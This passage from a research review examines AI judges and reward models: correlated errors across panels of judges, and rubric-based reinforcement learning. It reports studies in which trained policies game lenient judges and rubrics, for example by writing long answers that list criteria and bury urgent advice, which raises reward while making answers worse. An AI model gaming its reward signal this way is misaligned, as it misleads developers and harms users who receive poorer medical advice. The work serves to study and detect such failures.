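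That comparison included reward models of up to 32 billion parameters, ten times the size of Google's largest. It found diminishing returns from size, which the paper attributes to overconfidence in larger models. It did not test any of the methods in reinforcement learning, so it can't show whether they would have caught the lists or the missing numbers.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) makes a case for ensembles. It proves that gains on a proxy carry over to the true reward if the two are close on the base model's answers, and it derives how quickly an averaged ensemble converges. But an average converges on the true reward only if its members have no error in common, and the T5 reward models shared errors. Closeness on the base model's answers also gives little protection against hacks that the base model rarely produces, because rare answers contribute little to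 the measured distance.

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) provides a more direct test. It trained a model on grade-school mathematics problems, with judgements of the model's solutions as the reward. In one version the model judged its own solutions, and in another an ensemble of models judged them. Because the problems have known answers, accuracy could be measured exactly and independently of the judges. The reward was noticeably smoother with the ensemble, but in both versions accuracy rose at first and then fell while the reward kept rising.

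## Panels of AI judges from different companies

Even the separately pretrained T5 reward models shared an architecture, training text and preference comparisons. AI judges from different companies have less in common, because each company chooses its own architecture, training text and annotators. If that makes the judges' mistakes independent, developers could get most of the benefit of mixed sources by paying for access to several language models.

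### Three small judges in place of one large one

In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) proposed using a panel of AI judges from different companies. At the time, most people who used an AI judge relied on GPT-4 alone. The team, from the AI company Cohere, objected that GPT-4 was slow and expensive, and that models tend to favour their own answers. In a panel, each judge's favouritism would count for less.

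Their panel consisted of GPT-3.5 from OpenAI, Claude 3 Haiku from Anthropic and Cohere's own Command R. For factual questions, each judge marked an answer correct or incorrect by comparing it with a reference answer, and the majority decided. For open conversation, the team averaged the judges' ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.

The panel's agreement with human graders on three sets of factual questions, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.76, 0.91 and 0.87. GPT-4 scored 0.63, 0.84 and 0.83. The panel cost a seventh to an eighth as much to run, and it more evenly estimated the accuracy of the models it graded. On one set of harder questions, each judge that was also being graded inflated its own score more than any other judge did, and the panel reduced this effect.

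Much of the panel's gain over GPT-4 probably did not come from combining judges. Verga and colleagues suspected that GPT-4 was using its own knowledge instead of comparing the answer with the reference. When they told it not to overthink, its kappa on the first set rose from 0.63 to 0.73. Haiku alone scored 0.75, 0.89 and 0.87 on the three sets, at most 0.014 behind the panel and slightly ahead of it on the third. The panel did better on conversation, where its ranking of models correlated at 0.92 with the human ranking, compared with 0.88 for its best members.

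A judge's favouritism toward its own answers is an error specific to that judge, so averaging across the panel should reduce it. The study did not measure how much error the three judges shared.

### What nine judges are worth

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the shared part with a panel of nine judges from seven companies. OpenAI and Meta had two models each on the panel, and Anthropic, Google, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek had one each. The judges labeled items from three language inference benchmarks. In MNLI and SNLI, a judge reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, the judge picks the better of two explanations for a short story. Each item also had labels from 100 people, and Kohli sampled 1,000 items per benchmark, with equal shares of low, medium and high human disagreement.

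The majority of the 100 annotators counted as the right answer. For each judge, Kohli made a list of 1,000 ones and zeros, with a one wherever the judge was wrong, and calculated the correlation between every two lists. On MNLI, the 36 correlations ranged from 0.16 to 0.60 and averaged 0.391. The formula for the effective number of sources then gives

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18,

with a 95% interval from 2.07 to 2.31. These are the two votes in the title. The nine judges' average error varies from item to item about as much as the average error of two equally good judges who make independent mistakes. Any two of the nine would not do as well, because two judges with a correlation of 0.391 are worth only 1.44 votes. Five are worth 1.96, and at that correlation no number of judges can be worth more than 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

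All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 MNLI items. Independent judges with the same error rates would all be wrong on less than one. Nine people guessing at random among the three labels would all be wrong on about 26 items ((2/3)⁹ = 2.6%), about half as many as the judges. The judges shared at least one tendency, to label items "contradiction" when people did not. "Contradiction" was the right label for only 16.5% of items, but it made up 51% of the wrong labels on the items that every judge missed.

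The nine judges were unanimous on 319 items and wrong on 9.1% of those. With independent judges, that figure would be about 0.02%, so a developer who treated a unanimous panel as near-certain would be overconfident.

One objection is that these items are ambiguous. When 55 people choose one label and 45 another, judges who side with the 45 all count as wrong, although their answer is reasonable. Kohli therefore shuffled each judge's errors among items with similar human disagreement. The correlation would have survived the shuffling if ambiguity had caused it, but it fell to 0.06. The judges were still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of annotators agreed. By a similar calculation, ten human labels per item were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes, so ambiguity makes people's mistakes overlap too, though much less. The shuffle used only three levels of human disagreement,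 and some items may be harder for language models than for people. But items that are hard for all language models still produce shared errors in the panel.

### The panel against its best member

The next table compares the accuracy of the panel's majority vote with that of its best judge. RewardBench is a test in which judges pick the better of two answers to a prompt.

| Benchmark | Majority of nine | Best single judge | Effective votes |
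|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 2.18 |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 2.35 |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 2.48 |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% | 1.99 |

The comparison favours the single judge, because identifying the best one requires the correct answers. The best judge was Alibaba's Qwen3-32B on MNLI but Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI. A developer who picked Claude because of its SNLI result would have had 68.3% accuracy on MNLI, 3.7 points below the panel. The nine judges averaged 67.5% on MNLI. A panel is a sensible choice for someone who doesn't know which judge suits the task, but they could often find a better single judge with a few hundred human labels.

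More complex ways of combining the judges' votes did not help much. Kohli simulated a panel whose judges had the same individual error rates but voted independently, and its accuracy on MNLI was about 94%, 22 points above the real panel's. Weighting judges by their accuracy closed less than 1% of that gap. A method that estimates each judge's error rates from the votes alone did worse than a plain majority on MNLI, and at best it closed about a tenth of the gap, on AlphaNLI. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation between their errors from 0.39 to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

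More judges did not help either. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* tested 32 models on the same three tasks and found that they were worth 2.0 to 2.2 votes by Kohli's measure. It also compared the panel's votes with those of 100 human annotators. If the annotators split 60% to 40% between two labels, a perfect panel would do the same. The 32 judges matched the annotators' split about as closely as 2.3 randomly chosen people would on MNLI, 3.8 on SNLI and 3.4 on AlphaNLI.

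The choice of members made a small difference. The paper started with the five or seven most accurate judges and searched for better panels by replacing at most two of them. On all three tasks and a fourth on toxic comments, some replacement raised the majority vote's accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. The removed judges ranked between first and sixth in accuracy, and their replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd. The removed judges made much the same mistakes as those that stayed. The search used the correct answers to choose the panels and scored them on the same items, so the gain on new items may be smaller.

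### Which models make the same mistakes

In Kohli's panel, judges from the same company made only slightly more similar mistakes than judges from different companies. The two OpenAI models' errors had a correlation of 0.437 and the two Meta models' 0.435, compared with an average of 0.389 for pairs from different companies. The three highest correlations were all between companies: Claude and Google's Gemini (0.60), Claude and GPT-4o (0.59), and Mistral and DeepSeek (0.56). Two same-company pairs are too few to conclude firmly that the company isn't the main factor. But when Kohli kept only the best judge from each of the seven companies, the panel was equivalent to 1.93 independent votes, fewer than the 2.09 expected from seven judges with the panel's average correlation.

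Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared far more pairs of models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They used the answers of 349 models to about 12,000 multiple-choice questions from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and those of 71 models to about 14,000 questions from Helm, a Stanford leaderboard. When both models in a pair got a Helm question wrong, the two gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% for models choosing at random among the wrong options. On the Hugging Face questions, which have more options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

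They then fitted a regression to find which features of a pair predict higher agreement. On Helm, two models from the same company agreed 2.2 percentage points more often than two from different companies, other things being equal. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13.5 points more often. On the Hugging Face questions, the figures were 6.6 points for the same company, 7.6 for the same base architecture and 5.0 for accuracy. Company and architecture matter there, but most developers want accurate judges, and accurate judges tend to make the same errors even when they come from different companies.

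Errors in the answer key could produce some of this pattern, because accurate models that agree on the right answer would all be marked wrong. Kim and colleagues found a similar link between accuracy and shared error on a third task, where 20 models rated how well résumés fit job descriptions. This task had no answer key, only the researchers' own ratings, which could also be wrong in places. Errors in the keys and ratings would have to be very common to explain the whole effect.

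The same study used one model as a judge, with its answers as the key for grading other models. The judge marked correct answers wrong when its own answer was wrong, so it underrated models more accurate than itself. It overrated less accurate models because it marked a wrong answer correct whenever it had made the same mistake. This inflation was often larger for models from the judge's own company.

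*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reached a similar conclusion with a different measure of similarity, which also uses the probability that each model gives to every option. According to Kim and colleagues' summary, it found that more capable models make more similar mistakes and that judges favour models resembling themselves. Developers increasingly use AI models to check each other's work, so if the errors of the best models converge, the strongest available judge may be the one most likely to make the same mistakes as the model it checks.

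### Questions that every model gets wrong

A rule that combines models by picking one of their answers can't succeed when every answer is wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Josef Chen, 2026) gives a limit based on this. Let β be the share of questions that all models get wrong. Such a rule can be right at most 1 − β of the time, so it can beat the best model by at most that model's error rate minus β. In Kohli's MNLI test, the best judge was wrong on 28.2% of items and all nine judges were wrong on 5.1%, so the maximum possible gain was 23.1 points, while majority voting gained 0.2 points.

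Chen measured β on two hard benchmarks. On 500 mathematics problems, all 17 models failed on 5.2%. A standard statistical model, which assumes that one common factor causes all correlation between errors, underestimated this rate by a factor of about 2.5, even after calibration on the pairwise correlations. On a set of graduate-level science questions, at least one of 52 models was correct on each of the 130 questions that all of them had answered.

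Those two results differ partly because of the question format. The science questions have four options, and 52 random guessers would almost never all guess wrong. The mathematics problems require a written answer, so a lucky guess is unlikely. A β of zero on a multiple-choice test is therefore weak evidence about whether the models share errors.

A majority vote can capture little of the possible gain from combining models, as a benchmark of Colombian law shows. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models from 12 developers on 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. The models answered the questions themselves rather than judging other answers. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 90.5% right, and the majority vote got 84.3%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

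Manrique and colleagues conclude that the models collectively know the answers but that no voting rule can extract them. The 98.4% is weak evidence for collective knowledge, because 15 random guessers would include at least one correct answer 98.7% of the time (1 − 0.75¹⁵). Their more informative finding is that the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so their wrong votes add up in a majority vote.

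The vote also included weak models, the worst of which got 57.7% right. The average model got 74.6%, almost ten points less than the majority vote, which beat all but the four strongest of the 15 models. As in Kohli's test, a majority vote protects fairly well against picking a bad model but is a poor substitute for finding the best one. The four strongest models, from four different companies, form one tight cluster when the benchmark groups models by how often they chose the same option. Claude Opus 4.5 agreed more often with Gemini than with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

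### Judges that write no text

If judges from different companies make similar mistakes because they are all chatbots that reason in text, a judge of another design might make different ones. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested this with two *decision models*, Jev from TypeSafe and the Decider from Perplexity. These models read an answer and a rubric and return a probability for each permitted grade, without writing any text. The study compared them with three inexpensive language-model judges from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek on 5,003 grading decisions. The graded material came from seven benchmarks with human grades and included chemistry answers, essays by English learners and chatbot replies.

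The decision models were often as accurate as the language models at a small fraction of the cost, but they made similar mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch took the 84 wrong grades that Jev was most confident about, 12 from each of the seven sets of answers with graded scales. The three language models gave the same wrong grade in 242 of 252 verdicts, or 96.0%. Some overlap is expected, since judges that are all too strict will often give the same low grade. To allow for this, the researchers counted how often each language model gave that wrong grade to other answers with the same criterion and the same human grade. This gave a baseline of 50.3% for how often independent errors would match. For the Decider's most confident errors, the match rate was 86.5%, against a baseline of 47.9%.

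Not all of these were clearly errors. On the sets with several human raters, the raters had disagreed with one another on 62 of Jev's 72 most confident mistakes. The judges may also have missed grading conventions that the raters knew but the rubric left out. Still, the five judges agreed with one another more than with the human raters.

Shared mistakes limit what a developer can gain by using the two kinds of judge together. In a *cascade*, the cheap decision model grades everything and passes the cases it is unsure about to a language model. This beats the language model alone only on cases where the decision model is confident and right and the language model would have been wrong. Jev had few such cases. With the three inexpensive language models as backup, no cascade beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 percentage points, even when the researchers used the correct answers to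 choose the cut-off. Taking the median of the judges' grades did not reliably beat the best judge either.

The learner essays were an exception. The Decider's best version gave the same grade as the human raters 51.0% of the time, almost as often as the raters matched one another (51.4%). The language models agreed with the raters between 14% and 30% of the time, and Jev did about as badly as the worst of them. Rao and Callison-Burch could not explain this result. The Decider's developers had trained it on more than 600,000 labelled examples, most of them from a public collection of tasks, so it may have learned something about human grading that the other models did not, but nobody has tested this.

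However, the Decider is less independent than its design suggests. Perplexity built it by further training a Qwen language model, and the released training code uses a related OpenAI model to label some of the examples, one from the same family as the OpenAI judge in this test. A developer who buys judges from several companies may not know how much they learned from each other.

### Picking answers with a panel

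The tests so far measure how often judges are right about a fixed set of items, not what happens when a developer searches for the answers they score highest. Afrin and Shihab audited best-of-n, with up to 32 answers per prompt, for all 31 panels of one to five models that can be made from five reward models of three families.

On the audit's calibrated scale, panels of five overstated the quality of the answer they picked by an average of 0.107 less than single models did (95% interval 0.080 to 0.139). Their picks were also slightly better, as reported in the first section.

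No rule for combining scores picked reliably better answers than the plain average. At least one of the 32 candidate answers was correct for 44 of the 120 test problems, and the plain average picked a correct answer for 12. Using only the best single model gave 9, and CARE, a statistical method that estimates the judges' shared bias, gave 11. Using the lowest score, penalizing disagreement, and applying weights fitted to the error covariances gave 13 each. Every rule therefore missed an available correct answer on at least 31 problems.

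The rules did differ in how much they overstated quality. The best single model overstated it by 0.104 more than the average of five models. Covariance weighting was the only rule that did no worse than the plain average on this measure, and its 0.018 advantage was within the margin of error.

The audit does not settle whether the panels benefited from having several families, because its comparison by size mixes panels from one family with panels from several. The separate audit that found four reward models to be worth about 1.5 had no pair from different families for comparison, since both of its two-model panels used only models from the DeBERTa family.

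In another check, Afrin and Shihab had two scoring models from different families rank the same answers. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where one model tended, if anything, to rank lower the answers that the other ranked higher. Two good measures of quality would not be negatively correlated, so at least one of the models must have been a poor judge of open-ended answers. A panel can therefore be bad even if its scorers come from different families and make very different errors.

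## Different judges grading against the same rubric

Judges can also supply the reward during training, when the policy adapts to whatever they overrate. Judges used this way often grade against a shared rubric, so they all look for the same things. This makes their scores easier to compare, but any mistake in the rubric affects every judge's scores.

### How rubric-based training works

No program can check whether medical advice is good, so training a model to give it requires another source of reward. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) set out the method that the studies below build on. For each question, a language model receives a reference answer and writes a list of criteria for grading other answers. It weights each criterion and labels it essential (a fact or safety check without which the answer fails), important, optional or a pitfall (a common mistake).

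Training then repeats four steps:

1. The policy writes several answers to one question, usually 8 or 16.
2. A judge reads each answer together with the rubric and decides which criteria it meets.
3. A formula turns those decisions into a reward between 0 and 1.
4. The training algorithm compares each reward with the group's average. It makes answers above the average more likely and answers below it less likely.

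The algorithm is usually Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The usual formula adds up the weights of the criteria the answer meets and divides by the total weight.

Suppose a parent writes that their baby has a fever, and the rubric gives 5 points for explaining when to seek urgent care and 1 point for each of six minor pieces of advice, 11 points in all. A short answer that covers only urgent care scores 5/11 ≈ 0.45. A long answer that gives all six minor pieces of advice but omits urgent care scores 6/11 ≈ 0.55, so training favours it even though the judge applied the rubric perfectly.

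Some studies skip the formula and ask the judge for one overall rating of the answer against the whole rubric.

### Five judges and one rubric

*Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues at Berkeley, October 2026) tested how much the choice of judge matters. The team trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, on medical questions and separately on science questions. They kept the rubrics and training settings the same and changed only the judge.

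The medical test used the 3,931 English conversations in HealthBench, which come with rubrics written by physicians. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, graded the answers. The untrained policy scored 0.257, and the five trained policies scored between 0.296 (trained with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as judge) and 0.339 (trained with GPT-4o-mini as judge). The gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring trained policies (0.043) was about as large as the lowest-scoring policy's gain from training (0.039).

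Training made the policy's answers roughly two to three times as long under all four judges for which the study reports length. Training under gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, raised the share of answers reaching 4,000 characters from 4% to 97%. When the team capped answers at about that length, this policy scored 0.208, below the untrained model's 0.266 on the same questions. Adding a length penalty to training under GPT-4o-mini halved answer length without lowering the score.

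### Confidence weighting and the drop rule

Liu and colleagues then trained the policy under pairs of judges from different companies. Training on a plain average of Gemini's and DeepSeek-V3.1's ratings gave a score of 0.307, between the 0.296 and 0.338 from training with each judge alone. To improve on this, they developed RaRE (Rubrics as Rewards with Ensembles), which combines two rules.

*Confidence weighting* gives more say to a judge that is sure of its rating. Each judge rates an answer from 1 to 5. A language model chooses its output from a probability distribution, and some providers let users see those probabilities, so the team could read off how likely each of the five ratings was. The judge's expected rating is the average of the five ratings weighted by their probabilities, and its confidence is

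confidence = 1 / (1 + variance of the rating).

Confidence is 1 when all the probability is on one rating. It is lowest, at 0.2, when the judge is evenly split between ratings of 1 and 5. The reward is the confidence-weighted average of the expected ratings, divided by 5.

The *drop rule* applies to answers on which the judges disagree. It divides the gap between their ratings by 4, the largest possible gap, and if the result exceeds a threshold, it replaces the answer's reward with the average reward of the other answers in the group. GRPO learns only from how far each reward is from the group's average, so the answer no longer affects training. The team mostly used a threshold of 0.30, a gap of 1.2 points.

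An invented group of four answers shows both rules.

| Answer | Judge A: expected rating (confidence) | Judge B: expected rating (confidence) | Gap divided by 4 | Weighted reward | Reward after the drop rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 (1.0) | 3 (0.5) | 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 3 (1.0) | 3 (1.0) | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 3 (1.0) | 2 (1.0) | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 5 (1.0) | 2 (1.0) | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.61 |

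On answer 1, judge B is evenly split between ratings of 2 and 4, so its expected rating is 3, its variance is 1, and its confidence is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. The weighted average is (1 × 4 + 0.5 × 3)/1.5 = 3.67, which gives a reward of 0.73, compared with 0.70 for a plain average. On answer 4, both judges are certain but their ratings are three points apart. Without the drop rule, the answer's reward of 0.70 would be above the group's average of 0.63, and training would make the answer more likely. With the rule, the answer gets 0.61, the average of the other three, and has no effect on training.

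Confidence weighting helps only if confident judges are right more often. A judge that is sure of a wrong rating gets full weight.

### Does the pair beat the best single judge?

The next table shows the HealthBench scores. GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from another family, later regraded the saved answers of some policies.

| Training judge or judges | Graded by GPT-4o-mini | Graded by GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|
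| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.296 | 0.285 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.309 | 0.290 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.322 | not reported |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.338 | 0.332 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.339 | 0.308 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, plain average | 0.307 | not reported |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, drop rule | 0.347 | 0.322 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, confidence weighting | 0.330 | not reported |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, both rules | 0.364 | 0.355 |

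The best pair of judges scored 0.364, against 0.339 for the best single judge. But GPT-4o-mini was one of the judges in that pair and also graded the test, so the policy may have learned to suit that grader. Regrading with GLM shows that this does happen. The policy trained under GPT-4o-mini alone lost 3.1 points out of 100, while the one trained under DeepSeek lost 0.7. The best pair lost only 0.9 and stayed 2.3 points ahead of DeepSeek, now the best single judge. The other pair, Gemini and DeepSeek with the drop rule, lost its lead under GLM and scored a point below DeepSeek alone.

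The best pair's lead is therefore not just due to favouritism by the grader, but it may be partly luck. The paper reports training runs with five random seeds for the science test, but no repeats for HealthBench. The HealthBench confidence intervals come from resampling the questions, so they don't cover differences between training runs, which seem to be large. With Gemini and DeepSeek on a subset of 1,000 questions, the score was 0.314 without the drop rule, 0.273 when the rule dropped 2% of answers, 0.330 when it dropped 5%, and 0.301 when it dropped 9%. Dropping 2% of answers should hardly matter, yet the score fell by four points.

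The weighting formula had a similarly erratic effect. When the team measured a judge's confidence by the probability of its most likely rating, the score on the subset fell from 0.336 to 0.214, below the untrained model's. The two formulas often give similar weights, as in the example above, where both give judge B a confidence of 0.5 on answer 1. Such a large drop therefore suggests that training is very sensitive to details, or that scores vary a lot from run to run.

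It is also unclear which part of the method produces the gain. For DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, confidence weighting without the drop rule scored lower than either judge alone, and the drop rule with whole-number ratings scored lower still, at 0.295. When GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward and DeepSeek only decided which answers to drop, the score was 0.342, about the same as for GPT-4o-mini alone. Only confidence weighting and the drop rule together did clearly better. They may work only in combination, but a single lucky run would produce the same pattern.

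On GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science with an answer key, the best version scored 0.412 and the best single judge 0.406. The test half had 99 questions, so the margin is about 0.6 of a question, which Liu and colleagues say isn't statistically significant. They also tested one copy of each policy on all 198 questions with the options in ten different orders. The pair got 39.3% right, the best single judge 38.4%, and Alibaba's own tuned version of the same model 39.9%.

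### What the drop rule throws away

In further runs that paired GPT-4o-mini with a newer DeepSeek model, the rule dropped about a quarter of 25,600 answers. GPT-4o-mini had rated 99.6% of the dropped answers higher than the DeepSeek model had. Both judges used the same rubric, but GPT-4o-mini applied it more loosely.

One question was whether doctors may override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow to her mother. An essential criterion required the answer to state that they should not. The policy's answer argued that overriding the refusal could be justified. GPT-4o-mini rated it 4.99 and DeepSeek 1.96. DeepSeek's rating followed the rubric, but the drop rule discarded both ratings, so the policy got no penalty for violating the criterion. Dropping the answer is better than averaging the ratings, which might have rewarded it. But a developer who knew that GPT-4o-mini was the lenient judge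 would do better to use the lower rating. Liu and colleagues warn that the rule could discard cases in which only one judge notices a safety problem.

The drop rule also treats a difference in strictness as a disagreement. If one judge gave every answer exactly 1.5 points more than the other, the two would rank the answers identically and averaging their scores would be harmless, but the rule would discard every answer. Putting the judges on a common scale first would avoid this.

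### A weak judge and a strong judge

The Berkeley results came from runs of 100 training steps. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, from Scale AI, examined what the policy was learning in longer runs. The team trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions. In each subject, one run used a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and another used a strong one (gpt-oss-120b). A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the answers against the same rubrics, but its grades weren't used in training.

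Before training, the team measured how often each judge agreed with the panel's majority on individual criteria. The strong judge agreed on 92% of criteria in both medicine and science, and the weak judge on 83% in medicine and 76% in science. When the weak judge was wrong, it was mostly too lenient. In science, it wrongly credited 19.8% of criteria and wrongly rejected 4.4%, which fits the leniency the Berkeley team later saw.

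To find out whether the policy was exploiting the judge or improving, the team compared checkpoints 25 training steps apart. At each checkpoint, it collected the criteria that the training judge credited but had not credited at the previous one. The *exploitation rate* is the share of these new credits, by rubric weight, that all three panel members rejected. If the training judge newly credited 100 equally weighted criteria and the panel unanimously rejected 39, the rate would be 39%.

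Under the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Late in the medical run, about two thirds of the policy's apparent learning was false credit. Under the strong judge, the rate stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. The rate also rose by about 25 points for policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters trained under the weak judge in medicine.

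Requiring a unanimous rejection makes the rate a cautious estimate if the panel is right when it is unanimous. But frontier judges share many mistakes, and the team checked the panel against human experts on answers from older GPT-4 models, not on answers from policies trained to score well with a judge.

Results on HealthBench, which GPT-4.1 graded in this study, were similar. The medical policy trained under the weak judge rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The one trained under the strong judge reached 0.319 at step 350 and was still at 0.316 at step 450. This may explain why GPT-4o-mini appeared to be a better training judge than gpt-oss-120b in the Berkeley study. There, GPT-4o-mini also evaluated the policy it had trained, and the runs may have ended before the decline appeared. However, the two studies' steps differ in size, and the Berkeley judges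 gave overall ratings instead of a verdict on each criterion.

The weak judge gave about seven times as many false credits as the strong one, but the two made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions. Of 53,447 false credits, 36% were for meeting only part of a criterion, such as naming a treatment without the required dose. Another 35% were for something the answer only implied or left unsupported, and 29% were for something merely related to what the criterion asked for. These shares also barely changed during training or between subjects.

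Similar proportions don't prove that the judges were wrong about the same answers. Two judges could each make a third of their mistakes on multi-part criteria but on different answers, in which case using both would help. The method may also have made the proportions look more alike than they are. GPT-5.4 first summarized each mistake in a sentence that left out its topic, and a smaller model then sorted the sentences. Still, if two judges make the same kinds of mistakes, a policy can easily satisfy both by writing answers that touch on every criterion but fully meet few of them.

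The training judge's reward gave no indication of when to stop, because it peaked at or near the last checkpoint in all four runs, although the panel's scores for the weak-judge runs had peaked much earlier. The team found a warning sign that required no other judge. They put the rubric into the policy's prompt, collected the resulting answers, and measured how much less likely the policy was to write them without seeing the rubric. This difference shrinks as the policy learns what rubrics require. In all four runs it was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores. The measure depends on the answers written with the rubric in view being good, which the panel confirmed for the weak-judge runs. It can be used to decide when to stop training, but it doesn't correct the reward.

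### The rubric as a shared source of error

In the strong-judge medical run, the panel preferred the trained policy's answers to the original model's on 85.8% of questions when it had the rubric. Without the rubric, the same three models preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of questions. The training judge's reward and the panel's reward had stayed close together, so comparing those rewards alone would have suggested that little was wrong.

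On a 1 to 7 scale without the rubric, the trained policy's answers scored higher on completeness (+1.07) but lower on factual correctness (−0.85), relevance (−1.10), conciseness (−2.91) and overall quality (−1.02). The pattern was the same for each of the three judges. Adding a fourth frontier judge with the same rubric would probably not have changed the reward much, because the error came from the rubric's criteria.

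To see why, the team sorted 12,956 criteria from 500 rubrics. By weight, 90.2% rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a particular style, and 8.6% penalized errors or unwanted content. During training, the policy went from meeting 27.6% of the criteria that rewarded content to meeting 42.5%, but fell slightly on those that penalized it, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters and contained more false claims. Rubric authors can list what a good answer should mention much more easily than they can list all the ways an answer can go wrong.

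The reversal depends partly on how the team instructed the judges. For grading without the rubric, the team told them to count false claims and to prefer a short, accurate answer to a long list with several errors. That is a reasonable standard for medicine, but it goes against exactly what the policy had learned to do. More neutral instructions might have produced a smaller reversal.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) repeated the comparison with other models in four fields. Two judges from different model families, neither of which saw a rubric, compared a 4-billion-parameter model's answers from before and after rubric-based training.

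| Field | DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model | GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

Both judges preferred the untrained model only in medicine. In science, one preferred the trained model and the other the untrained one, and in writing both almost always preferred the trained one. Rubric-based training evidently does not always make answers worse. It may improve writing, or the judges may share a preference for the kind of writing it produces. Human readers could show which explanation is right, but neither study had people compare the trained model's answers with the untrained model's.

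In medicine, the same paper also used criteria that were written by practising clinicians and not used in training, such as whether an answer states an urgent referral clearly. The trained model's score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on ordinary HealthBench rubrics but fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on the clinicians' criteria. Its reply to a parent whose baby had a fever was more than 10,000 characters long and failed both of the clinicians' criteria for that case.

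*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* mainly blames adding up points, as in the invented fever example. The team edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and measured how the reward changed. Naming a specific item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the key advice lowered it by 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. A policy can therefore gain more reward by listing terms than it loses by omitting the key advice.

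The remedy is a gate inside the rubric: the criteria are divided into a few groups, and an answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in that group. Suppose the invented rubric puts urgent care in a group with two of the minor points, worth 7 together, and the other four minor points in a second group. The long answer without urgent care now earns 4/11 = 0.36 instead of 0.55. An answer that covers only the first group earns 7/11 = 0.64. However, the short answer that covers only urgent care earns nothing, even though it gets the main thing right.

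Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered a third of the loss on the clinicians' criteria. A fuller version, which also rewrote each group and added a condition that cancels the group's points, scored 36.8. That was better than the 26.0 from adding up points, but still much worse than the 54.1 of the model before rubric training. Shortening the rubric-trained policy's answers by 42% did not change the score, and grading with a judge from another family did not change the ranking of the methods.

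The Berkeley study contains a sign of the same problem. HealthBench marks 132 of its English questions as true emergencies, and the untrained model scored 0.381 on them. All seven policies for which the study gives a breakdown, five trained under single judges and two under pairs, scored between 1 and 6 points lower. Each drop is small for so few questions, but all seven policies got worse, and these are the questions where a buried referral would do the most harm. The overall gain from combining judges did not extend to them.

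A policy seems to find an error of this kind sooner when the feature that triggers it is more common among good answers. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known errors in a rubric judge by adding a fixed bonus to its score whenever an answer had a certain superficial feature, such as a particular tone or format. In six of eight settings, the policy learned to produce the feature while the score without the bonus stalled or fell. This began between steps 68 and 478, and in both datasets it began sooner when the feature was more common among good answers at the start of training. Thorough answers tend to meet more criteria and to be longer, so a bias toward length is probably one of the easier errors to find.

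### Exploits that carry over to other judges

Both the Berkeley and the Scale AI studies check a policy with judges that were not used to train it. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses such a check to measure reward hacking, tracking how much the gap between the training judge's score and that of a stronger judge from another model family grows during training. A constant bias in either judge doesn't affect how the gap changes. But if the policy finds something that misleads both judges, the gap doesn't grow.

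In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (March 2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale showed that this can happen. They used gpt-oss-120b's scores as a stand-in for true quality and trained smaller Qwen models as judges to reproduce them. Some judges gave a score immediately, while others first reasoned in writing, which they had learned by imitating gpt-oss-120b's reasoning. The team then trained policies under each judge.

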